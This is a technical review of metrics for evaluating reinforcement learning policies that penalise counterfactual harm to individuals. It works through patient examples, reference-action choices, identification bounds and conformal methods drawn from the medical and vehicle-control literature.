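# Evaluating reinforcement learning policies that penalise harm to individuals: metrics, environments and interpretation of results

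## Average return and harm to individuals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses recorded or simulated experience to learn a rule for choosing a series of actions. Examples include adjusting a patient's medication from month to month and steering a truck into a parking bay, where each decision changes the situation for the next. Most methods are designed to find the rule with the best average results. Some newer ones also subtract a penalty when a decision is likely to leave a person worse off than a stated alternative would have. Testing such a method means measuring how much the penalty lowers average results and how much harm it prevents. The harm prevented is difficult to measure because it involves a comparison with something that did not happen.

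Researchers have built such methods for medical treatment and vehicle control. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise harm in sequences of treatment decisions and apply their method to HIV drug therapy. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, limit the harm that a simulated rover and tractor-trailer do, compared with what would have happened if the vehicle had braked.

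### States, actions and outcomes

A clinic might see the same patients at two visits and choose between surgery and medication each time. The state is what the clinic knows about a patient at a visit (test results, age, earlier treatment), and the action is the treatment it chooses. An outcome follows the action, and then a new state at the next visit. The outcome is a number that is higher when the patient does better. It is called the "outcome" in medical studies and the "reward" in much of the literature. A policy is a rule that turns the state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the next state and the expected outcome depend on the current state and action, and not on how the patient reached that state.

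The return is the sum of the outcomes over time, usually with later outcomes discounted. An outcome t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues set γ at 0.9, so an outcome of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. Standard reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) presents this standard form before adding any safety requirement.

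A program that plays a game can try an action and observe the result. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of hospital patients with breathlessness, explains that safety and ethics usually rule this out in medicine. Researchers instead train and evaluate policies on a fixed set of past records, called logged data. Each row holds a state, the action taken, the outcome and the next state. The rule the doctors used to choose actions, which is often unknown, is called the behaviour policy.

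A patient at a given visit has two potential outcomes, one after surgery and one after medication. Both have a definite value whichever action the clinic takes, but the record contains only the outcome of the action taken. Individual harm occurs when the outcome under the chosen action is worse than the outcome under a reference action. Because this comparison requires both outcomes, individual harm cannot be observed directly from the record.

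### Four patients

Li and colleagues introduce the problem with four patients who face two decisions each. All four start in the same state and move to the same second state. The individual numbers below are invented, but their totals and harm rates match the published example.

| Patient | Step 1: surgery | Step 1: medication | Step 2: surgery | Step 2: medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
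| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

Surgery has the higher total at both steps, so without discounting, the policy with the highest return chooses surgery twice, for a return of 18 + 12 = 30. Patients 3 and 4 would have done better on medication both times, so four of the eight decisions are harmful, a harm rate of one half. A policy that chooses surgery first and then medication has a return of 18 + 11 = 29, which is one point lower, but it halves the harm rate because only two of the eight decisions are harmful.

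That halving depends on counting decisions rather than people. Patients 3 and 4 still have the first operation, so half of the people suffer harm at least once under either policy.

In this table, return and harm conflict because the state leaves out differences between the patients. All four share a state, so the policy has to treat them alike. If the state included whatever separates patients 1 and 2 from patients 3 and 4, a policy could operate on the first pair and medicate the second, for a return of 39 and no harm. A penalty makes the policy more cautious about the missing differences, while better information about the patients would allow the state to include some of them.

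A positive average effect can hide harm to individuals even when there is only one decision. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average effect is positive, so a decision-maker who looks only at averages treats everybody. Groups with the same average effect can also have different rates of harm. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) compares a group in which a drug helps 80% of people and harms 20% with a group in which it helps 60% and does nothing for the rest. On an outcome that is either good (1) or bad (0), the average effect is 0.6 in both groups.

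### Training with a harm penalty

The method of Li and colleagues has two stages. In the first they attach a harm estimate to every logged record. They regress the outcome on the state separately for each action, which gives an expected outcome under surgery and another under medication, and they estimate in a similar way how widely outcomes scatter around each expectation. From the gap between the expectations and the amount of scatter they calculate the probability that a person in that state does worse under the recorded action than under the reference action. The calculation also needs the correlation between one person's two potential outcomes. Ordinary data do not reveal it, so they assume a value. Then they replace the recorded outcome Y:

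adjusted outcome = Y − β × estimated harm rate

The penalty weight β converts harm into units of outcome. With β = 3, a record with an estimated harm rate of 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.6.

In the second stage they train a policy on the adjusted records by fitted Q-iteration, a method that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to Ernst and colleagues in 2005. The algorithm estimates the total adjusted outcome that will follow if the clinic takes a given action in a given state and chooses well from then on. The estimate usually starts at zero everywhere. In each round, the target for every record is its own adjusted outcome plus γ times the highest current estimate for the next state. A regression is fitted to those targets, and its predictions become the new estimate. The first round's estimate covers one step, the second's covers two, and so on. After the last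 round, the policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), a study of children on heart and lung support, runs ten rounds, with a separate regression for each of three actions.

If the harm rates are known exactly, the example of the four patients shows how β changes the policy. Medication is the reference, so it carries no penalty. Surgery harms half of the patients at each step, so its penalty is β/2. At the second step the average outcome is 3 for surgery and 2.75 for medication, and the penalty makes medication the better choice once β exceeds 0.5. At the first step the averages are 4.5 and 3.5, so β must exceed 2. Any value between 0.5 and 2 therefore yields surgery followed by medication. A larger value yields medication twice, with a total return of 25 across the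 four patients and no harm. The two steps can be considered separately only because the first treatment does not affect the second state. In general, the algorithm must also account for later consequences.

Li and colleagues call the discounted sum of adjusted outcomes the "return". "Penalised return" is less misleading, because a policy can raise this sum by avoiding harm even if patients' average outcome gets worse. In the table, operating twice has the higher return for the four patients together (30 against 29), but at β = 1 it has the lower penalised return (30 − 4 = 26 against 29 − 2 = 27).

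How large β should be is partly a moral question, and its value is hard to interpret on its own. Wu and colleagues interpret it for a single decision with a good-or-bad outcome. They limit harm, for example to no more than 5% of people, and look for the rule with the best average outcome within that limit. When the limit constrains the choice, the best rule treats a group only if the share of people treatment helps exceeds 1 + β times the share it harms. With β = 1, treatment has to help more than two people for each one it harms. Li and colleagues likewise argue that each β corresponds to some limit on discounted harm over the whole sequence. But their outcomes are not simply good or bad, so β does not set a fixed ratio of people helped to people harmed, and a β of 3 may be a much milder penalty in one study than in another.

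The penalty is applied to the data, so the learning algorithm does not change. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that other algorithms for logged data could use the same adjustment, though their experiments use only fitted Q-iteration. Running the same second stage on the original outcomes produces the harm-unaware policy for comparison. If everything else stays fixed, a difference between the two policies reflects the penalty.

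Fitted Q-iteration can fail for reasons unrelated to harm. Its regression labels depend on the previous round's estimates, unlike the fixed labels of ordinary regression, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them "moving targets". *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that fitted-Q methods can diverge even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the right answer. Theorists usually rule this out by assuming that the class also contains every target the algorithm could generate from it. Li and colleagues make that assumption when they bound the shortfall of their learned policy, and they also assume that the estimates are linear in chosen features. Their experiments use a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which the theorem does not cover, so the evidence for the policies they trained has to come from evaluation.

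### Low averages, high variance and broken limits

People object to policies on several grounds that resemble individual harm, and a policy can fail on one of them while passing on another.

A policy can have a low average return and harm nobody. Prescribing medication twice gives the four patients 25 points, the least of any policy open to the clinic, but it harms nobody when harm is measured against medication. Policies with equal average returns can also cause different amounts of harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, but by their calculation one patient in ten is killed by the second treatment and would have lived without it.

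Variance measures how widely outcomes spread, whatever the cause. Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference between penalising variance and penalising harm with an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the market and can expect $100 back, with a standard deviation of $100. An automated assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. The trade leaves Alice better off in every case, so it does no harm relative to leaving the investment alone. An assistant that maximises expected money minus a multiple of the variance never makes that trade, whatever the multiple, and with a large enough multiple it cancels the investment. This is because the variance penalty includes market swings that Alice would have faced anyway, while a harm penalty includes only the losses that the assistant adds.

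A safety limit is a fixed threshold, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance from an obstacle. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how designers impose such limits, either at every moment or on the expected total of some cost. A policy can break a limit without doing harm. For example, if a vehicle is already sliding towards a wall and will hit it even under full braking, a policy that does no worse than braking has done no harm. In the rover simulation of Vaskov and colleagues, the braking policy would not have kept the rover within its limits from half of the starting positions. They also had a practical reason for distinguishing these cases. A common training scheme raises the penalty for as long as violations continue, so if some violations are unavoidable, the penalty grows indefinitely and learning becomes unstable. A policy can also do harm while staying within a limit, since a dose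 below the permitted maximum can still leave a particular patient worse off than no dose.

A harm rate reflects only what the outcome measure includes, so side effects need separate attention. Wu and colleagues open with the sepsis drug Xigris, which lowered 28-day mortality by about 6 percentage points in a trial where 31% of the control group died. A later analysis linked the drug to a 1.5-point rise in serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. The case is a good reason to worry about harm, but it fits their definition poorly because they measure benefit and harm on the same outcome. If that outcome is survival, a patient who lives through a serious bleed does not count as harmed. Li and colleagues also use a single outcome and leave multiple outcomes to future research.

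### What an evaluator has to measure

To compare policies, an evaluator needs each policy's return without the penalty and the harm it causes. The evaluator also needs to know whether the harm figure counts harmful decisions or harmed people. Penalised return cannot replace the two separate figures because it combines them using a weight the designer chose.

The evaluator also needs a reference against which to measure harm. Li and colleagues rank the actions beforehand, for instance by how aggressive a treatment is, and compare the action taken with a chosen lower-ranked one. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when the question concerns a medicine, and standard clinical practice when it concerns a doctor's negligence. The choice of reference can reverse a result. If surgery becomes the reference in the four-patient table, operating twice does no harm, and prescribing medication twice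 does harm in half of the decisions, because patients 1 and 2 lose the benefit of their operations. A weak reference also makes the policy under test look less harmful. Vaskov and colleagues' reference policy for the tractor-trailer brakes hard and holds the wheels at their current angle, so a collision that the driver could have avoided only by swerving counts as no harm.

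## How individual harm is defined and counted

Harm has a frequency and a size, and Li and colleagues define a measure for each. The harm rate is the probability that a person does worse under the action in question than under the reference action. The harm value is the average size of the loss, where people who lose nothing count as zero. For people in state x, an action a and a reference action a′, the two definitions amount to

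HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x )

HQ(x; a, a′) = E[ max(0, Y(a′) − Y(a)) | X = x ]

HR is the harm rate and HQ is the harm value. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the same person's potential outcomes at one step, and Pr and E are the probability and the average among people in that state.

In the table of four patients, medication is the reference and surgery is the action being evaluated. At step 1, patients 3 and 4 each score 2 after surgery and would have scored 4 after medication. The harm rate is 2/4 = 0.5, and the harm value is (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1. At step 2, patient 3 scores 2 points lower than after medication, and patient 4 scores 3 points lower. The harm rate is still 0.5, but the harm value rises to 5/4 = 1.25.

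Richens and colleagues prove that the average effect of an action equals its average benefit minus its average harm. Surgery at step 2 benefits patient 1 by 4 and patient 2 by 2, an average of 1.5 across the four patients. Subtracting the average harm of 1.25 leaves 0.25, which is the difference between the two averages in the table (3 and 2.75). A policy that maximises the average will increase harm by any amount if benefit increases even slightly more. In the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* (2026), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern recount a dispute in medicine over whether this is acceptable. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl argue that harm should count for more than benefit.

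### Choosing the reference

Li and colleagues rank the actions beforehand, but they also give a formal definition in which the action in question is the one with the better average outcome. The two conflict whenever an aggressive treatment has the worse average outcome. Because the formulas work for any pair of actions, an evaluator can avoid the conflict by choosing one reference action and using it throughout.

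The simplest reference is a single fixed action, such as no treatment. Li and colleagues also allow the reference to be whatever an existing policy would do in the patient's current state. If a clinic already operates at the first visit and medicates at the second, a new policy of operating twice can do harm only at the second visit. The harm figure then includes only harm from the change in policy, not any harm in current practice.

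Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that the reference action always gets a harm score of zero. They imagine a doctor who prescribes the usual medication to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the usual medication is also the reference, the doctor has done no harm by this measure. Richens and colleagues reply that the reference depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment, even if guidelines required the drug, because comparing the drug with itself always gives zero.

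Beckers and colleagues prefer to judge the outcome against a default utility, a set level of well-being, instead of a reference action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default and an alternative could have led to a better one. The amount of harm is how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. Suppose custom calls for a $20 tip, but a diner has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter is $4, because the diner could have left at most $5. If there are several alternatives, Beckers and colleagues use the one that gives the most harm.

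The choice of reference changes the results for the first step of the four-patient example:

| Reference | Surgery: harm rate | Surgery: harm value | Medication: harm rate | Medication: harm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgery | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Default utility of 3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Default utility of 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

With a default utility of 5, both treatments cause harm, because each leaves two patients below 5 who would have done better on the other. With a default of 3, medication leaves nobody below the default. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will choose different defaults. In their medical example, a medication keeps a patient stable at half of full health, while surgery restores full health but carries a small risk of death. The medication does more harm to a patient who finds anything less than full health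 unacceptable, while surgery does more harm to one who has lived with the medication for years and regards that condition as normal.

### A disagreement about two treatments

Richens and colleagues imagine two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The mild treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while the risky one cures 80% and kills 20%. The two camps reach different figures for the harm these treatments do. Richens and colleagues compare each with no treatment, so the mild one harms nobody and the risky one harms 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have survived untreated.

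Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default outcome and compare each treatment with every other option. Of the 20% of patients who die after the mild treatment, four in five would have survived the risky one, so the mild treatment harms 16% of patients. They count the risky treatment as harming 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it.

Beckers and colleagues' account of causation explains the gap between 16% and 20%. If they counted only deaths that another option would have prevented, the risky treatment would also score 16%. The treatment kills another 4% of patients who would have died of the disease anyway, and Beckers and colleagues include them because the treatment killed them before the disease could. Richens and colleagues have a separate version of their measure for such cases, in which the evaluator excludes some of the routes by which an action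 affects the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the evaluator too much freedom to choose the answer.

Richens and colleagues defend their figures by pointing to medical practice, where researchers usually measure a drug's harms against a placebo or a control group. If a drug works less well than its rival for some patients, researchers call it less effective for those patients, and they call it harmful only if it does worse than no treatment. Beckers and colleagues answer that, with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A doctor who wanted only to minimise harm would then leave patients untreated rather than give them the risky treatment, even though it raises survival from 50% to 80%. Under Beckers and colleagues' own method, with the same default and the same assumptions about the patients, treating nobody would harm 46% of them.

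That answer is strong against anyone who judges a policy by harm alone, but weaker against a harm penalty. Richens and colleagues choose the action with the highest expected outcome minus λ times the expected harm, where λ plays the same role as β but multiplies the harm value. The risky treatment scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the rule selects no treatment only if λ exceeds 3. A fixed reference action also keeps return and harm distinct for an evaluator who reports both. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, a missed chance to help a patient lowers the return and can also raise the harm. Their definition also requires each person's outcome under every available action, and they prove that computing it is intractable in general, although they expect small models to be manageable.

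### Outcome, threshold and size

An evaluator must also decide which outcome to compare. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 trial of surgery for early prostate cancer, in which surgery did not improve survival but reduced many patients' quality of life. An evaluator who compared only survival would miss that loss. The scale used to measure the outcome affects the harm value but not the harm rate. If an evaluator replaces a measurement with its logarithm, every person who did worse at a given step still did worse, but the sizes of the losses change, which can change how two policies rank by harm value.

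Li and colleagues set no minimum size for harm, so any loss counts. If the clinic ignored losses of 2 points or less, the harm rate of surgery would fall from one half to zero at step 1 and to one quarter at step 2. Beckers and colleagues suggest a different kind of margin, replacing the single default with a range, such as the range of acceptable tips, and treating outcomes within it as neither harm nor benefit.

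Without a threshold, a harm rate can be high even when the losses are tiny. Suppose two drugs have the same average outcome and the difference between them varies from person to person along a bell curve. Whichever drug is given, half of the people do worse than they would have on the other, so the harm rate is one half. Increasing the standard deviation of the difference from 0.01 points to 10 raises the harm value from 0.004 to about 4 but leaves the harm rate unchanged.

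A harm value has the opposite weakness, since one severe loss can produce the same average as many trivial ones. Dividing the harm value by the harm rate gives the average loss among the people who lose, which is 2 points at step 1 of the four-patient example and 2.5 at step 2. The word "harm" may also refer to different measures across studies, or even within one study. Li and colleagues, for example, penalise the harm rate in training, but the "average harm" in their simulations is an average loss.

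### Decisions, people and time

In the four-patient example, replacing the second surgery with medication halves the number of harmful decisions but not the number of people harmed. Comparing patients' total points gives the same number of people harmed, because patients 3 and 4 each finish with 2 + 3 = 5 points, compared with 4 + 3 = 7 if they receive only medication.

| Policy | Harmful decisions | People who end below their medication total | Average shortfall per person |
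|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery twice | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 2.25 |
| Surgery, then medication | 2 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Medication twice | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The change does help patients 3 and 4, whose shortfalls fall from 4 and 5 points to 2 points each, as reflected in the last column. Saying that the new policy "halves harm" is therefore correct for the number of harmful decisions and incorrect for the number of people harmed, and it slightly understates the reduction in the average shortfall.

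The gap between the share of decisions that cause harm and the share of people harmed can grow with the number of decisions. Suppose a programme treats each patient monthly for 60 months, and 5% of treatment decisions cause harm. If the same patients are harmed every month, the policy harms 5% of people. If each patient instead has an independent 5% chance of harm each month, about 95% of people are harmed at least once.

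Beckers and colleagues add that people object more strongly when harm falls on a few. Most people judge a policy that is certain to harm one known person differently from one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, even though the expected total harm is equal. As one remedy, they sketch a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average harm in a named group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. An overall harm rate is not enough to determine whether a policy would incur that penalty.

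The time span of each comparison also affects the result. Li and colleagues compare immediate outcomes at each step, starting from the patient's current state. Richens and colleagues suggest a similar step-by-step penalty for reinforcement learning, with a standard treatment rule as the reference. Both approaches can penalise a treatment that hurts now but helps later. Suppose a patient has an operation and scores 2 this month and 8 next month, but would otherwise have scored 4 in both months. The patient gains 2 points overall, but the step-by-step measure records a loss of 2 in the first month. It records no gain from the operation in the second month, because by then both of the actions being compared start from the patient's improved condition.

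The measure can miss delayed harm for the same reason. A drug might raise a patient's score from 4 to 6 this month but leave it at 1 instead of 5 next month, whatever the clinic does then. The patient loses 2 points overall, yet neither monthly comparison shows a loss. The return includes the later decline, so training may still steer the policy away from the drug if enough patients react this way. If only a few do, other patients' gains can outweigh their losses in the return, and the harm penalty does not protect them.

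Comparing each person's total over the whole period avoids both errors, but it requires the person's full trajectory under the reference policy, which usually means using a simulator. A later gain can also cancel an earlier loss. A patient who spends a month in severe pain and then recovers may count as unharmed, so an evaluator who cares about such episodes also needs the step-by-step figure.

### From the harm of an action to the harm of a policy

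HR(x; a, a′) describes what would happen if everyone in state x received action a. A policy may give that action to only some of them. If a clinic chose half of the four patients at random for surgery at step 1, surgery would still harm half of the people who received it, but the clinic would on average harm only a quarter of all patients. The harm of a policy therefore depends on which action it chooses in each state and on how often patients reach that state. Li and colleagues express it as a discounted sum,

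J_HR(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t × HR(X_t; A_t, a′) ]

where π is the policy, X_t is the state at step t, A_t is the action the policy takes there, and E_π is the average over the courses that patients follow under the policy. With γ = 0.9, operating twice on the four patients scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Surgery followed by medication scores 0.5, and medication followed by surgery scores 0.45, although the last two policies both make two harmful decisions out of eight. The sum is not a percentage. Over an unlimited number of steps it can reach 10, so a limit of 0.05 on this sum is much stricter than a limit of 5% on harmful decisions.

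A policy that always takes the reference action must score zero. The average harm formula printed for Li and colleagues' simulations fails this test. It adds up the losses from action 1 relative to action 0 over all people and steps, with no term for the action the policy chose, so it gives the harm that action 1 would have caused if everyone had received it. Applied to the four patients, it gives (2 + 2 + 2 + 3)/8, or about 1.1, for every policy, including medication twice. In the simulations, treatment affects later states, so policies can still differ on this measure, but only because they lead people into different states. The simulation code may include the missing term.

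The same test can fail in two other ways. Li and colleagues estimate harm rates from data with a formula based on the normal distribution. If the reference action is compared with itself, the difference in averages is zero and the formula gives a harm rate of one half, or zero divided by zero if the assumed correlation between the two outcomes is exactly 1. A program that uses the formula must set the harm rate to zero as a special case. The test can also fail when the reference policy is random. If a clinic assigns surgery or medication by coin toss and an evaluator tosses a second coin for the reference, the clinic appears to harm a quarter of the four patients relative to its own policy. Using the same toss for both removes the error.

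### A drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a dose–response model from a published meta-analysis of randomised trials in patients with schizophrenia and related disorders. The outcome is the improvement in a patient's symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, and the reference is a dose of zero. The model is

improvement = θ₁ × dose + θ₂ × f(dose) + noise

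where f is a smooth curve that rises with the dose. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary around averages of 0.937 and −1.156, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10. Because θ₂ is negative on average, the benefit of a higher dose levels off and then declines. The spread of possible effects keeps growing with the dose, so more patients do worse than they would have done without the drug.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that a dose below 19.3 mg can reduce expected harm by 90% while lowering improvement by only 2%. The published parameters imply that this dose is about 16.3 mg, not 17.3 mg, which would reduce harm by about 78% and improvement by 0.9%.

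The expected harm was also small before any reduction, which the percentages do not show. At 19.3 mg, the parameters give an average improvement of 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, with roughly 4 patients in 1,000 doing worse than they would have without the drug. A 90% reduction lowers the expected harm to about 0.0005 points. Even with λ at 100, the penalty at 19.3 mg is only half a point.

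These figures are small partly because the model gives each patient the same noise at every dose. The noise cancels when Richens and colleagues compare a dose with zero, so only variation in the drug's effect can produce harm. They take that variation from the random coefficients, which in a meta-analysis usually describe differences between trials. Differences between individual patients could be much larger, in which case the harm would be larger too. The outcome also covers only symptoms, so a patient whose symptoms improve but who suffers a serious side effect does not count as harmed at any dose.

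## What data can and cannot reveal about harm

A large enough randomised trial shows the distribution of outcomes under the treatment and under the reference action. It never shows both outcomes for the same patient, and harm depends on how those two outcomes compare. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die on a drug and 10% die on a placebo. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results, but the harm rate is zero in the first and 10% in the second. A larger trial would measure the death rates more precisely but could not distinguish between the two possibilities.

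### The range of possible harm

When an outcome is either good or bad, a trial gives the share of good outcomes under treatment, p1, and under the reference action, p0. Let h be the unknown share of people harmed by treatment, meaning those who would have a bad outcome under treatment but a good one under the reference action. Given h, the trial results determine the shares of people who would benefit from treatment, have a good outcome either way, or have a bad outcome either way.

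| | Good under reference | Bad under reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good under treatment | p0 − h | p1 − p0 + h | p1 |
| Bad under treatment | h | 1 − p1 − h | 1 − p1 |
| Total | p0 | 1 − p0 | 1 |

No share of people can be negative, so h must be at least 0, at least p0 − p1, at most p0 and at most 1 − p1. Together these conditions give

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

In words, treatment cannot harm more people than would have done well without it, or more people than do badly with it.

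Suppose 55% of patients do well under the reference and 65% do well under treatment. The harm rate then lies between 0 and 0.35, because treatment could help 10% of patients and harm nobody, or help 45% and harm 35%. If the two outcomes are independent, the harm rate is 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.1925. Independence is often unlikely, since patients with mild disease tend to do well under either action. If an evaluator can defend the assumption that the outcomes are not negatively correlated, 0.1925 becomes the upper limit.

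Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these bounds are as narrow as the data allow, because every value between them fits the trial results. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified. The interval shrinks to a single value only when everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the two actions, for example when nobody survives without treatment.

The bounds assume that p0 and p1 are known. A trial supplies them directly, but logged data do so only if the state includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Harm estimates from clinical records are therefore also uncertain because the state may omit some of these factors.

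### Narrowing the bounds with information about people

Kallus narrows the bounds by calculating them for each group of people with similar characteristics and then averaging across the groups. In the invented example below, two groups of equal size have the same combined success rates as before.

| | p0 | p1 | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
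| Group B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Everyone, using the groups | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |

The lower bound rises because treatment makes group A worse off on average, so it must harm some of the group's members. Kallus ran a simulation with seven characteristics and made them steadily more predictive of the outcome. The bounds narrowed from 0 and 0.5 to a single value of 0.25.

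Kallus also applied the method to an experiment in France that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. On average, public counselling did slightly better than private counselling, so a government might switch from private to public. Without information about the participants, the lower bound on harm from that switch was zero. When their characteristics were included, the lower bound and the lower end of its confidence interval were both above zero. Some people who would have found work with private counselling must therefore have stayed unemployed with public counselling. Kallus reached the same conclusion about moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling, even though the characteristics did not predict the outcome very well.

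That conclusion does not require an accurate model of who benefits. In any group, the share of people harmed is at least as large as the average loss. If a poor model selects the wrong group, the calculated lower bound is too low but still valid. Kallus chooses the groups with one part of the data and measures their losses with another, so that chance patterns in the first part are not mistaken for harm. The method does not identify the people harmed. To look for them, Kallus suggests starting with people whose characteristics predict a negative average effect.

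For a single decision, trial data can show that treating everybody harms someone, but they cannot show that the best policy based on the same characteristics does. Kallus proves that a harm rate of zero is always consistent with the data for a policy that picks the action with the better average in every group the data distinguish. In the two-group example, that policy treats only group B, and its harm rate relative to the reference lies between 0 and 0.10 of the whole population. An evaluator who reports a definite positive harm rate for it must assume something about how each person's outcomes under the two actions pair up.

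### Assuming a correlation

Li and colleagues make such an assumption because their penalty needs one number for each record. They use a Gaussian copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen correlation ρ. If both outcomes follow normal distributions, the difference between them is also normal, and the harm rate is the probability that this difference is negative:

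HR(x; a, a′) = Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ ), where σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′

Here r(x, a) is the average outcome of action a in state x, σ_a is the standard deviation of that outcome, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

For example, an action may have an average outcome 0.5 points better than the reference's, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The harm value also follows from the same assumptions.

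| Outcome correlation ρ | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 1, everybody gains exactly 0.5 points, so nobody loses. Every row is equally consistent with the same trial data. Moving from ρ = 0 to 0.5 reduces the harm rate by about 15% but the harm value by more than 40%, so a policy that looks robust when measured by harm rate may not be robust when measured by harm value.

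No value of ρ is cautious in every state. If the action were 0.5 points worse than the reference on average, the harm rate would be 0.64 at ρ = 0, 0.69 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 1. Li and colleagues recommend varying ρ over a plausible range, as they do in their HIV experiment.

Varying ρ explores only part of the uncertainty, because the Gaussian copula also restricts the form of the pairing. Kallus gives bounds for continuous outcomes without this restriction. For the action with the 0.5-point advantage, they allow a harm rate anywhere from 0 to about 0.80, twice the highest value in the table. At the upper end, the action makes most people slightly worse off and a minority much better off. This pairing may be implausible, but a trial could not rule it out.

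The formula also requires outcomes that are close to normal. Li and colleagues derive it by treating the outcomes as jointly normal, which is a stronger condition than the Gaussian copula from which they say it follows. With the good-or-bad outcome from earlier (p0 = 0.55, p1 = 0.65), the formula gives a harm rate of 0.44 at ρ = 0. The correct value under independence is 0.1925, and no pairing of the outcomes can produce more than 0.35. The formula is wrong here because it treats the difference between a patient's two outcomes as normal, and therefore almost never exactly zero, whereas many patients have the same outcome under both actions.

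For any ρ below 1, the formula gives the reference action a harm rate of 0.5, even though that action is harmless by definition. If a program does not correct this error, the effect of the penalty could be reversed. At β = 3, every record with the reference action would lose 1.5 points, while a record with an action that is better on average would lose less. Training would then push the policy away from the reference action.

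### Limiting harm without knowing the pairing

Jin and Egami avoid choosing a correlation. Their method, conformal policy learning, produces a policy whose harm stays within a chosen limit α under every pairing that the data allow:

Pr( Y(π(X)) < Y(0) ) ≤ α

A policy with harm limit α harms at most αm of m new people on average. Those m people include the ones who stay on the reference action, so a policy with a 2.5% limit that treats half of the population may harm up to 5% of the people it treats.

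The method has to learn from examples of harm, but analysts cannot identify any in trial data. Jin and Egami therefore use proxy labels. They flag each treated person who had a bad outcome and each person on the reference action who had a good one. Anyone whom treatment would harm would have a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it, and so is flagged in either arm of the trial. Many other people are flagged too, so the flags overstate how common harm is.

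To reduce the overstatement, Jin and Egami use whichever arm is expected to produce fewer unnecessary flags for a given kind of person. With success rates of 0.55 and 0.65, they would flag 55% of people in the reference arm but 35% in the treatment arm, so they would use the treatment arm. The 35% equals the upper bound min(p0, 1 − p1), so when the predictions are accurate, the method gives the highest harm rate consistent with the two success rates.

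One part of the trial data serves to train a model that ranks people for treatment. For each new person, the program then counts the flagged people in the remaining data who rank at least as high, and calculates

p = (1 + number of such people) / (1 + number of people in the remaining data)

It treats the new patient if p is no greater than α. Suppose the remaining data contain 199 people and α is 2.5%. If four flagged people rank at least as high as the new patient, p = 5/200 = 0.025 and the patient receives treatment. If there are five, p = 0.03 and the patient does not.

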